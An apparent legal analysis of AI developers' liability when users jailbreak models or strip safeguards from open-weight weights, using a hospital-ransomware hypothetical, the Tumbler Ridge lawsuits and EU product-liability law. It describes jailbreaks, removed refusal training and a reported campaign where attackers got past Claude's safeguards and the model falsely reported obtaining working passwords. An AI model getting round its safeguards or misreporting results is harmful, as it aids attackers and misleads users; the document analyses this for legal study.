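OpenAI knew more about the user in the Tumbler Ridge cases. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged and banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Its staff discussed calling the police and decided against it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). Victims, relatives and the province have sued OpenAI, and the victims and relatives accuse it of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter.

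In a motion to dismiss that became public on December 7, OpenAI denied that a chatbot's developer owes the "special duty to warn" that therapists owe when a patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also said ChatGPT had refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The therapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. *Tarasoff* is an exception to the rule that people ordinarily have no duty to warn strangers about someone else's plans.

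OpenAI has good reasons to resist extending that exception. Unlike a therapist, who knows the patient, a developer sees text from enormous numbers of people, many of them writing fiction or venting. A broad duty to warn could send the police to many harmless users and discourage people from discussing violent thoughts with anyone. But these reasons apply only to the claim that OpenAI failed to warn. The plaintiffs also say that ChatGPT's answers made violence easier, and a company that does something risky owes the victim reasonable care even if it has no special relationship with her.

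Judges in these cases have so far ruled on other matters. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs secret in the Tumbler Ridge litigation. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked at the request of the woman he had threatened. OpenAI says it suspended the account when it first learned of the situation, while her lawyer says it had refused to act for months, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Such an order gives a stranger some protection, but it doesn't establish that a developer must compensate strangers whom a user has injured.

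### Whether only sophisticated jailbreaks should break the chain

One possible compromise is to treat a jailbreak as a superseding cause only if it was sophisticated. The developer would be liable for harm when a user got past its safeguards with a trivial trick, but not when doing so took expertise. This seems fair and would let judges dismiss some cases early.

The person who finds a jailbreak is often not the person who uses it, so it is unclear whose effort should count. In variant B of the hospital case, an expert spent forty hours finding the jailbreak and the extortionist copied it in minutes. If the expert's effort counts, the developer escapes liability even if it ignored the public posting for months, as it could in variant A. If the extortionist's effort counts, the developer is liable even though its safeguards withstood a skilled attacker for forty hours. Attackers can also automate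 the search, so a complex jailbreak does not necessarily take a skilled person to find.

The rule would also work badly for the most dangerous kinds of misuse. A developer trying to prevent its model from helping with biological weapons has to worry about skilled, patient attackers, because they are the most likely to succeed. If their skill ended the developer's responsibility, the developer would not be liable for failing to stop the people it most needed to stop.

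An attack's sophistication already matters to breach and causation in a negligence claim. If the safeguards were as strong as reasonable care required, the developer was not careless and is not liable. If they were weaker, but the attack would have defeated reasonable safeguards too, the carelessness was not a but-for cause. The compromise therefore changes the outcome only when the developer was careless and reasonable safeguards would have stopped the attack, and then it is hard to see why the attacker's skill should excuse the developer. Superseding cause is better kept for kinds of harm unrelated to the safeguards.

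### Gun shops, car dealers and negligent entrustment

Developers have a stronger argument from the law on ordinary sellers. According to comment h to section 19 of the Restatement (Third), selling cars and firearms is traditionally an acceptable business even though some buyers will foreseeably misuse them. The comment adds that it would be "troublesome" simply to let juries decide whether a shop should have screened its customers better. Judges should first consider whether the seller had any duty, and they have often found none. Ramakrishnan cites the comment to show that courts keep even negligence liability narrow when a defendant merely distributes a useful product. He thinks courts may need to tailor AI developers' duties in a similar way.

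New York's highest court took this approach in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), in which victims of shootings with illegally obtained handguns sued the manufacturers for careless marketing. The court held that the manufacturers owed the victims no duty, partly because several people had handled the guns before the criminals got them. (A federal statute has since given gun makers and dealers broad immunity.) The developer of a closed model deals with the criminal directly, so *Hamilton* supports its defense less than the car dealer cases do.

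The main exception for sellers is negligent entrustment, which makes a person liable for supplying something dangerous to someone he knows, or has reason to know, is likely to misuse it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a store sold a rifle to a man who was visibly drunk, and he shot his former girlfriend. Florida's highest court held that she could recover from the store. The clerk only had to notice that this buyer was drunk, not investigate every buyer.

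An AI developer can resemble either kind of seller, depending on what it knows about the customer. When a customer opens an account, the developer knows about as much as a car dealer does. After the customer has asked for ransomware twenty times, the developer may know as much as the clerk at K-Mart. Unlike a gun shop, which hands over the rifle once, the developer of a closed model provides help with every answer and can stop at any point.

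Parties will dispute what a developer knew, because its software processes far more conversations than its employees read. A court would have to decide whether the developer "knew" about a conversation that a filter flagged and nobody read. A ruling that it did would discourage monitoring, while the opposite ruling would reward a company for ignoring its own alerts. Asking what the developer had "reason to know" avoids part of the problem, since a careful company would arrange for a person or another program to act on serious alerts.

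In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI employees had read Van Rootselaar's conversations and closed her account, which would normally end the entrustment. But according to IT之家, she was commenting on new versions of ChatGPT that autumn, months after the ban, so she had evidently regained access. The plaintiffs can ask whether OpenAI took reasonable steps to keep her out. OpenAI says her use then fell by more than 90%, and she spoke of moving to other AI tools. That makes it harder for the plaintiffs to show that ChatGPT's help still mattered by the time of the attack.

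### Marginal uplift

Marginal uplift is the help a model gave beyond what the wrongdoer could have got elsewhere. It is the main issue in variant C of the hospital case, where a free model would have given the extortionist the same help. If he would have used the free model had the developer's model refused, the hospital would have shut down anyway, and the developer's carelessness was not a but-for cause.

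Some invented figures show how much uplift a plaintiff might need. Imagine 100 novices who each try to write working ransomware, and assume that anyone who could succeed without the developer's model could also succeed with it. If *p* is the share who succeed with the model and *q* the share who would succeed without it, then the chance that a successful attacker needed the model is

(*p* − *q*) / *p*

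This is more than one half only if *p* is more than twice *q*.

| Alternative open to the novices | Succeed without the model | Succeed with it | Chance that a successful attacker needed the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing better than a search engine | 5 | 30 | 83% |
| A weaker free model | 20 | 30 | 33% |
| An equally good free model (variant C) | 30 | 30 | 0% |

If these averages were the only evidence, the victims in the first row would win and those in the second would all lose. But in the second row the model increased successful attacks by half, so the developer's carelessness was responsible for a third of them. Courts have faced similar arithmetic in suits over toxic chemicals, and some have required evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk.

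Courts rarely decide cases on averages alone. The extortionist's computer might show that he had tried the free model first and failed, or that he gave up on ransomware each time a model refused him. How he would have responded to a refusal matters more than which alternatives were available, because a lazy or impatient criminal may give up after one refusal even if he could download a free model.

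This is hard to prove even with good records. Researchers can compare how volunteers do with different tools, but the attacks have to be simulated and the volunteers are not criminals. The results also go out of date quickly. By the time of trial, free models may easily do what only a few paid models could do when the attack happened, so jurors will need evidence of what models could do then. The jailbreak matters too, because some make a model noticeably less capable. The developer probably has the best evidence on all this from its own testing, but the patient has the burden of proof.

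Variant C becomes harder to resolve if the free model's developer was also careless. Each company could argue that the user would have gone to the other, and if courts accepted that argument from both, neither would ever pay damages. When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, tort law treats both as causes. But the free model played no part in the hospital case except as an available substitute. A court would have to stretch the rule to cover an unused substitute, and it is not clear that many would.

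### A documented hacking campaign

A hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and reported that November raises most of these issues. According to the company, attackers got past Claude's safeguards and used the model against about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The company banned the accounts, warned the targets it had identified and told the authorities.

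If one of the targets sued Anthropic, foreseeability would be easy to show, because the company already tested its models for hacking ability and monitored accounts for hacking. Factual causation would be harder to show. The hackers relied mostly on ordinary, publicly available hacking tools, and a state-backed group presumably had skilled people. The model seems to have contributed speed and scale more than any ability the group lacked. The added speed and scale could still be decisive for a particular victim if, without the model, the group would have had too few people to reach that victim among its thirty targets.

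The model also sometimes hindered the attackers by reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work. The victim would need to show that reasonable monitoring would have caught the campaign before the attackers breached its network, not just before they breached the last of the thirty.

### Dividing the damages

When several wrongdoers cause one injury, jurors in most states assign each a percentage of the fault. It is not yet known how they will divide fault between AI companies and users. *California cases to watch in 2026* quotes a lawyer who says this type of litigation "has not been tested". Cases about inadequate security are the nearest guide. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked a customer in a bar's parking lot, and the jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the bar for poor security and 5% on the customer.

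Suppose a jury in the hospital case assigns 75% of the fault to the extortionist, 20% to the developer and 5% to the hospital for keeping poor backups. The patient's losses total $3 million, with $2 million for medical costs and lost earnings and $1 million for pain and suffering. The extortionist has no money. The amount the developer owes then depends heavily on which state's law applies.

| Rule | What the developer could have to pay the patient |
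|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share | $0.6 million |
| California: full liability for financial losses, own share of pain and suffering | $2.2 million |
| The missing 75% is split among those who can pay, in proportion to fault | $2.4 million |
| A defendant that failed to guard against a specific crime also pays the criminal's share | $2.85 million |
| Each defendant is liable for everything | $3 million |

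A developer that pays more than its share can usually seek the excess from the others. It could recover a little from the hospital but nothing from the extortionist, even if the terms of use require him to cover the developer's losses. If the hospital sued, its 5% share would reduce its award.

The strongest objection to the higher figures is that a company with a fifth of the fault pays nearly all the damages simply because it has money. But when the criminal cannot pay his share, someone else must bear it, and under the first rule in the table that is the injured patient, who did nothing wrong. That rule also has an odd effect when the defendant was supposed to stop the crime. The more wicked the extortionist appears, the more fault jurors will assign to him and the less the developer will owe, even though safeguards exist to stop such users.

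The Restatement (Third) adopts the fourth rule in the table for this reason. The rule fits the hospital case closely because the safeguard existed to prevent this kind of crime. States can reject the rule, and many have moved toward making each defendant pay only its own share. European law is closer to the rule in the last row, because a third party's act generally does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the victim.

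Punishing users does little to compensate victims. Krook proposes new criminal offenses for people who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. Such offenses might deter some extortionists, but imprisonment makes them even less able to pay for a victim's medical care. Lawsuits are also less of a deterrent to users who cannot pay damages, which is part of the economic case for holding developers liable.

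## Open weights, deployers and other links in the supply chain

So far, the hospital case has involved only one company. But many people use a model through another company's service or run a copy they have downloaded. The patient then has more parties to sue, and each can try to shift blame to another.

### What each party controls

A product liability claim can reach every company in the chain of sale, but a negligence claim depends on what each party could have done to prevent the harm.

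| Party | What it controls | Precautions it could take |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Weights, filters, its own customers' accounts | Train refusals, screen answers, suspend accounts, repair safeguards |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Training data, and the weights until release | Remove dangerous material, test altered copies, delay or limit the release |
| Cloud host | The computers and its customers' accounts | Check identities, act on reports of abuse |
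| Deployer | System instructions, added filters, its own users' accounts | Keep the developer's filters on, watch for misuse |
| Person who alters a model | The altered copy | Leave the safeguards in place, or not share the copy |
| User | His requests and what he does with the answers | Not commit the crime |

System instructions are standing directions that a deployer gives the model before any user request. For example, a deployer can use them to restrict a model to programming questions.

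Dividing control this way can leave gaps in monitoring. If a deployer serves thousands of people through one account, the developer may see their requests without knowing who sent them. The deployer knows who its users are but may not read their requests. A cloud host that only rents out computers may not see the requests or know who sent them.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes an economic theory that would place liability on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. For a closed model, that is often the developer, because one improved filter protects every service that uses the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but hosts and deployers may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.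 The companies can agree by contract on who ultimately pays, but that contract does not bind the injured person.

A deployer can also be careless in choosing a model. Gabison and Xian compare this to negligent hiring, in which an employer fails to check a worker who then injures someone. A deployer would have trouble defending its choice of a model known to write ransomware on request if a similar model refused to.

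### When a deployer weakens the filters

Suppose a company sells a programming assistant that runs on the developer's closed model. The developer lets business customers turn off its hacking filter for security work. The company turns the filter off for everyone because users have complained about refusals, and the extortionist then uses the assistant to write his ransomware.

The deployer is easier to hold liable because it dropped a precaution it already had and exposed the public to the result. The developer would probably rely on the component-part rule, under which the maker of a part is liable for harm done by the finished product only if the part itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building it into the product.

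*O'Neil v. Crane Co* (2012), decided by the Supreme Court of California, is a leading case on such suppliers. Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs in the engine and boiler rooms of a Navy aircraft carrier in the 1960s and later died of a cancer caused by asbestos. His family sued two companies that had supplied valves and pumps for the ship about twenty years before he served on it. Some of that equipment had originally contained asbestos parts, but the Navy had long since replaced them, and the dust O'Neil breathed came from other companies' products.

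The court ruled for the suppliers on both strict liability and negligence. It held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or the manufacturer "participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use". The suppliers were not liable merely because they could have foreseen the use of asbestos with their equipment.

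This ruling helps the AI developer less than it helps the valve maker, because the developer's own product contributed to the harm: the model wrote the ransomware, whereas the valves did not produce the asbestos dust. A better argument for the developer is that the model was not defective when supplied, because the filter was on. That argument is weak if any customer could turn the filter off without explanation, since the developer was then also selling the unfiltered model. It is stronger if the developer gave the option only to security firms it had checked, and the deployer broke a promise not to offer the unfiltered model to the public. If the developer's engineers helped the deployer remove the filter from a public service, a court could find that they participated substantially in creating the danger.

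The developer could also argue substantial modification, meaning that someone changed the product after the sale and made it dangerous. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic molding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, because it had no duty to design a safety feature that nobody could get around. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a claim proceed over a forklift with a removable overhead guard, because a jury could find that the manufacturer had built the forklift to be used without it. By analogy, the developer's argument would be stronger if the deployer had to defeat a filter than if the filter came with an off switch.

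Some states protect manufacturers less. In *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984), New Jersey's highest court held that a manufacturer could still be liable after a substantial alteration if the alteration was foreseeable and the original design contributed to the injury.

### Whether releasing the weights was careless

In variant D of the hospital case, the user ran a downloaded copy of an open-weight model after someone had removed its safeguards. That person may be anonymous, and the developer can cite *Robinson* because someone else destroyed the model's safety feature. The patient's best reply is that the developer made its mistake earlier, by releasing a model whose safeguards it knew people would remove.

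She would have good evidence that the developer knew. The UK AI Security Institute warned in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that refusal training is often easy to reverse. Thousands of model versions with that training stripped out are already available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Even intact safeguards may do little. Government evaluators found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, as TechInformed reports in *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

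A jury would therefore have to compare the release with the developer's alternatives. The developer could have offered the model only through its own website, given the weights only to vetted researchers, or waited until defenders had prepared. At a minimum, it could have tested a copy with the safeguards removed, since criminals would be using that version and testing only the version that refuses would reveal little about the danger. OpenAI tested such copies of its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained copies to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, then compared them with existing models.

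The patient would still have to prove, without account records, that this model helped the attacker. Ramakrishnan points out that the requirement to prove causation therefore gives developers an incentive to choose the riskier form of release. Nothing would offset that incentive under strict liability, but under negligence a jury would at least be more likely to find a developer careless if it released weights without a good reason.

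Courts sometimes accept weaker proof of causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act was careless because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. This could help the patient argue that a more careful release would have prevented the attack, but it would not identify whose model the extortionist used. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let victims of a drug recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares when nobody could tell who had made which pills. The patient would have trouble extending that rule to AI because models differ in what they can do, while the pills were interchangeable.

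### Arguments for and against liability for a release

The main argument for liability is that a developer cannot repair or recall model weights once people have downloaded them, so the decision to release them is its last chance to protect strangers. Developers also have plenty of warning about what such models can do. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

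The argument against liability starts with the benefits of open-weight models. Companies can run them without sending private data to the developer, and nobody can change or withdraw a model they depend on. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also requires access to the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of uses that commercial developers had little reason to support, such as speech models for the Māori language and a phone app that diagnoses cassava disease without an internet connection. Open models also put downward pressure on prices. According to Mozilla, the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a test index and cost 60% as much.

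Open models also benefit people who defend computer systems. Moonshot argues that they help teams check old software that rarely gets a security review (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Low cost matters for this work, though attackers can get the same prices. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

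A negligence standard takes the benefits of a release into account, but most of them go to people other than the developer. The threat of large damages could therefore still discourage releases that do more good than harm.

Developers also point out that if an American company keeps its weights private, a criminal can download a Chinese model instead, and an American judgment may be hard to collect in China. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open and closed models as repeatedly catching up with each other, so the effect of any one company's restraint may not last long. American liability could push honest users toward foreign models without much reducing what criminals can do.

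The argument has a limit, because substitutes reduce the benefits of a release as well as its harm. Suppose a release would add $10 million a month in harm and $5 million a month in benefits, compared with the free models already available. If an equally good foreign model arrives in four months, the release adds $40 million in harm and $20 million in benefits. If it arrives in two years, the totals are $240 million and $120 million. Either way, the release does more harm than good. A substitute reduces both totals, and in a particular case it may defeat proof of causation, as in variant C, but it does not by itself make a careless release reasonable.

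Mozilla reports that Washington considered banning open-weight models in 2026 but decided against it. A developer could cite that decision as official acceptance of open release, but a government can reasonably permit an activity in general and leave courts to decide whether someone did it carelessly.

### Why negligence can reach a free release

Product liability covers only commercial distribution. A free release can count as commercial if the developer uses it to promote another part of its business, but Ramakrishnan thinks a release with no such motive almost certainly does not. The European Union likewise exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

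Moonshot's Kimi K3 is free to download, but releasing it can still serve the company's business. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, the license requires companies that sell access to models and earn over $20 million a year to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Very large commercial users must display the model's name. Moonshot also sells access to its models itself, so a court could easily find that the release was commercial. A court would be much less likely to find this if a university released a model for research.

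Courts could extend product liability to every free release, but Ramakrishnan warns that this would make the wrong people liable. Product liability covers the whole chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who built a free app on a defective model could be liable alongside the company that trained it. Negligence avoids this problem because liability depends on what each person should reasonably have done. A hobbyist might have had no way to discover the defect, while the developer had the money and staff to test for it. Unless a court creates an exception, the developer owes reasonable care whether or not it charged for the weights.

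### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer that releases a model's weights can still limit what the model learns. It is harder for users to add knowledge the model never had than to remove its refusals.

The research results are most encouraging for biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. Further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text largely failed to restore the missing knowledge. The models were more than ten times as resistant to this retraining as models with earlier safeguards, and they lost no measured ability in other subjects. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a request, and they were very small by 2026 standards.

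Moonshot tried the approach on hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far larger model whose weights it promised to release by November 4, 2026. Maier explains that the company had found that the model's growing hacking ability came from security material in its general data and security tasks in a later stage of training. It removed both but kept ordinary programming. It then tested whether the model could turn recently disclosed flaws in real software into working attacks. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

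The cuts therefore prevented only about one in ten of the successes, while the rest of the new training more than doubled the model's score. The difference from biology makes sense because a model can learn to program without reading about pathogens, but most of what it needs to program well also helps it hack. Ransomware in particular consists largely of ordinary operations such as finding and encrypting files.

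In variant D, the patient could use Moonshot's experiment to show that filtering is feasible for a large commercial model. She would have more trouble showing that filtering would have stopped the extortionist. If filtering prevents one success in ten, it is much more likely than not that he would have succeeded anyway. She would have to argue for much more aggressive filtering, which might make the model worse at ordinary programming, or return to the claim that the developer should not have released the weights. In a case about biological weapons, a failure to filter could be much stronger evidence of negligence.

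### How far open models trail closed ones

By late 2026 the best open-weight models were a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a general index and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap in hacking may be wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. AISI found a gap of four to seven months for the models it tested in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released through most of 2025.

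Moonshot argues that its release does not extend the limits of AI hacking because closed models that have been public for at least three months remain ahead. But those models come with filters and account monitoring, which can limit how much help a criminal gets from them. The fairer comparison is with other models he could use without safeguards. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and this is a better argument for Moonshot than the closed models' lead.

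The gap also makes harm easier to foresee. By the time a developer releases weights, other companies and government testers may have spent months documenting what closed models of similar ability can do. The developer would then find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Defenders can use the same months to repair their systems with the help of closed models, so a developer may prevent harm by delaying the release, even if it eventually releases the same model.

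A shorter gap strengthens closed-model developers' defense in variant C. A jailbreak that gave the extortionist help he could not get elsewhere in June might give him nothing new by December.

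## What statutes and bills say in Europe and the United States

European legislators have settled whether an AI model is a product and whose expectations of its safety count, two questions American judges are still deciding. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took every care, and it covers software, including AI systems. Bills in the US Congress would adopt parts of this approach, but none has passed. The best-known state laws require developers to disclose safety information but do not compensate victims.

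### Start date and adoption

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 requires the EU's 27 member states to change their own laws by December 9, 2026. The original text covered products placed on the market after that date, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) added products first supplied on the date itself. Models released earlier stay under a 1985 directive, and lawyers disputed whether that one covered software. An older model comes under the new rules only after a substantial modification, which roughly means a change that makes the product more dangerous and that the developer's first risk assessment did not foresee. A new filter is unlikely to qualify, but retraining that greatly improved a model's hacking ability might.

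Many EU states are late in adopting the Product Liability Directive, though at least four had done so by early December. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on October 27, while Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

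The delay could cost victims money. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a person cannot enforce an unimplemented directive against a private company. Judges must read existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim may have a claim against the state for its delay. A patient in Madrid could still have a weaker claim against the developer than a patient in Munich.

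### What the patient and the hospital could claim

Only individuals, not organizations, can claim under the directive. The patient in the hospital case qualifies even though she never used the model. She could recover her medical costs and lost earnings, and compensation for pain and suffering if her country's law allows it. The developer cannot limit its liability to her by contract, and a member state cannot cap it. Only her own fault, or that of someone she is responsible for, can reduce her award, so the hospital's poor backups would not reduce it.

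The hospital has no claim of its own under the directive, because organizations cannot sue under it. The directive also excludes property used only for work, data used for work, and purely financial loss, and these exclusions cover almost everything the hospital lost. If the hospital had compensated the patient for her late treatment, national law might let it take over her claim and recover that payment. For its own losses, it would have to rely on national fault rules, which the directive leaves in place.

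If the developer is outside the EU, victims can also sue the company that imported the product into the EU or the developer's authorized representative there. A patient injured with the help of a Chinese model might therefore be able to collect compensation from someone in Europe.

### Whether a jailbreak makes the model defective

Under the directive, software is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and a company that provides an AI system is a manufacturer. But information is not a product, and neither is source code by itself. The developer might argue that ransomware is only code and therefore not a product. The patient would answer that her claim is about the model, which is running software, and not the text it produced.

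A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Under the recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide judges but do not bind them, the standard is what the public at large expects, so a product can still be defective even if it gave the extortionist exactly what he wanted. Warning people that jailbreaks exist does not help the developer either, because warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

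Judges must consider all the circumstances, including any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. One recital adds that a product can be defective "on account of its cybersecurity vulnerability". That would clearly cover a flaw that let a stranger hijack a user's email assistant. It less clearly covers a jailbreak, in which the user uses a working product to harm someone else. The patient could also point to a rule for products whose whole purpose is to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms, which counts a failure to prevent it toward a finding of defect. That rule would fit a filter that one company sells to screen another company's model, but it fits a general-purpose model badly because people buy such a model to get work done.

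The developer's best argument comes from the directive's reference to "reasonably foreseeable use". The recitals extend this to some misuse, but their examples are misuse by a machine operator who loses concentration and by a child. Another recital refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which does not describe extortion because extortion, though predictable, is unlawful.

The patient can reply that the recital about lawful behavior explains a rule of proof, not the definition of a defect, and that the directive's list of relevant circumstances is open-ended. More importantly, Article 13 provides that a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defective product, and the accompanying recital gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. Doing that is usually a crime, so the drafters cannot have thought that a crime always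 takes the product outside the directive. This seems the better reading, though a developer can answer that the drafters were thinking of attacks on the product, not crimes committed with it.

Article 13 helps the patient only after she proves a defect. American courts treat the extortionist's crime mainly as an issue of proximate cause, but in Europe the parties would dispute it earlier, when arguing about what safety the public could expect.

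The directive does not specify how many hours of expert effort a safeguard should withstand. In variant B, where an expert needed forty hours, the judge would probably look at what other developers had achieved. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the patient would have to prove more than that a competitor's filter was stronger. As with the American risk-utility test, much of the evidence would be the same as in a negligence suit.

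### Missing updates and the state of the art

In Variant A, where the developer had known of the jailbreak for six weeks, the patient's case is much easier to win in Europe than in California, where jurors consider whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture. A European manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses that defense if the product was still under its control and the defect is a lack of updates needed to maintain safety. A closed model remains under the developer's control for as long as the developer can update it.

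The directive takes a defense away from manufacturers that don't supply updates, but it doesn't oblige anyone to supply them. It also gives no grace period, so the developer could be liable on the second day as well as in the sixth week if by then the model was less safe than people could expect. In a negligence suit, however, the developer could defend itself by showing that it had worked on the repair as fast as anyone could.

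A separate defense protects a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the manufacturer controlled the product. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. This defense looks weak even in variant B, because an outside expert did discover the jailbreak. Developers also know that every model has some jailbreaks. They have no method of removing all of them, but the defense does not cover discoverable defects just because nobody could fix them.

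States may exclude this defense if they had already dropped it, or for particular kinds of product if they justify doing so. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft law leaves it out.

### Rules that ease proof

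The patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. This evidence could include the extortionist's chat logs, test results and the reports the developer received about the jailbreak. If the developer refuses to disclose it, the court presumes that the model was defective.

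The directive contains several other presumptions, all of which the developer can rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- It presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use, such as a glass bottle exploding.
- It presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
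- It presumes defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the missing element is likely.

The malfunction presumption probably will not help the patient, because the recitals mention lawful behavior in connection with it. The last presumption fits AI much better. The recitals name machine learning as an example of complexity, and the patient would not have to explain how the model works to show that her difficulties are excessive.

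These rules would also change the burden of proof in variant C, in which a free model would have given the extortionist the same help. An American plaintiff has to prove that the extortionist would not have used the free model, but if a European court presumed causation, the developer would have to prove that the extortionist would have used it.

National drafts already differ. Freeman and colleagues note that Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order a company to create new documents by compiling existing information, while Finland's limits orders to how existing evidence is presented and excludes fines. Finland and Sweden also describe the difficulty a claimant must face in less demanding words than the directive, and Reed Smith doubts whether they are free to do so.

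### Open-weight models

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Its recitals describe free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, change and pass on. Kimi K3 probably falls outside the exemption because its release served Moonshot's business. A university that released a model for research would probably be exempt. If a company then built the university's model into a paid service, the company, not the university, would be liable for the model's defects.

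In variant D, someone had removed the safeguards from a downloaded copy. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer, but an anonymous hobbyist who posts a modified copy for free does not. The original developer would try to prove that the defect arose after release and outside its control. The patient would have to argue that the model was defective from the start because its safeguards were so easy to remove.

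The definition of substantial modification generally excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw in its initial risk assessment. If a careful developer had tested a version of its model with the safeguards removed before releasing the model, a business that later sold such a version could argue that the modification was not substantial and that the business was therefore not the manufacturer.

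### European safety duties as evidence of a defect

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also reduce the large-scale risks they find and report serious incidents.

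A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detail. Developers that sign it commit to safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaking. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must also assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is done properly. They must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. In variant A, the patient could use records of these arrangements to find out who was responsible for dealing with the jailbreak during the six weeks and whether they had the means to fix it.

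A developer that had skipped adversarial testing would face legal risk, but the patient might not get an automatic presumption of defect. The developer could argue that testing is a duty on the company, not a safety requirement for the product, and that Article 55 addresses society-wide risks, not risks to one hospital. Breaching the code would be even weaker evidence, because signing it is optional. The test records may help the patient more than any presumption, particularly if they described a similar jailbreak.

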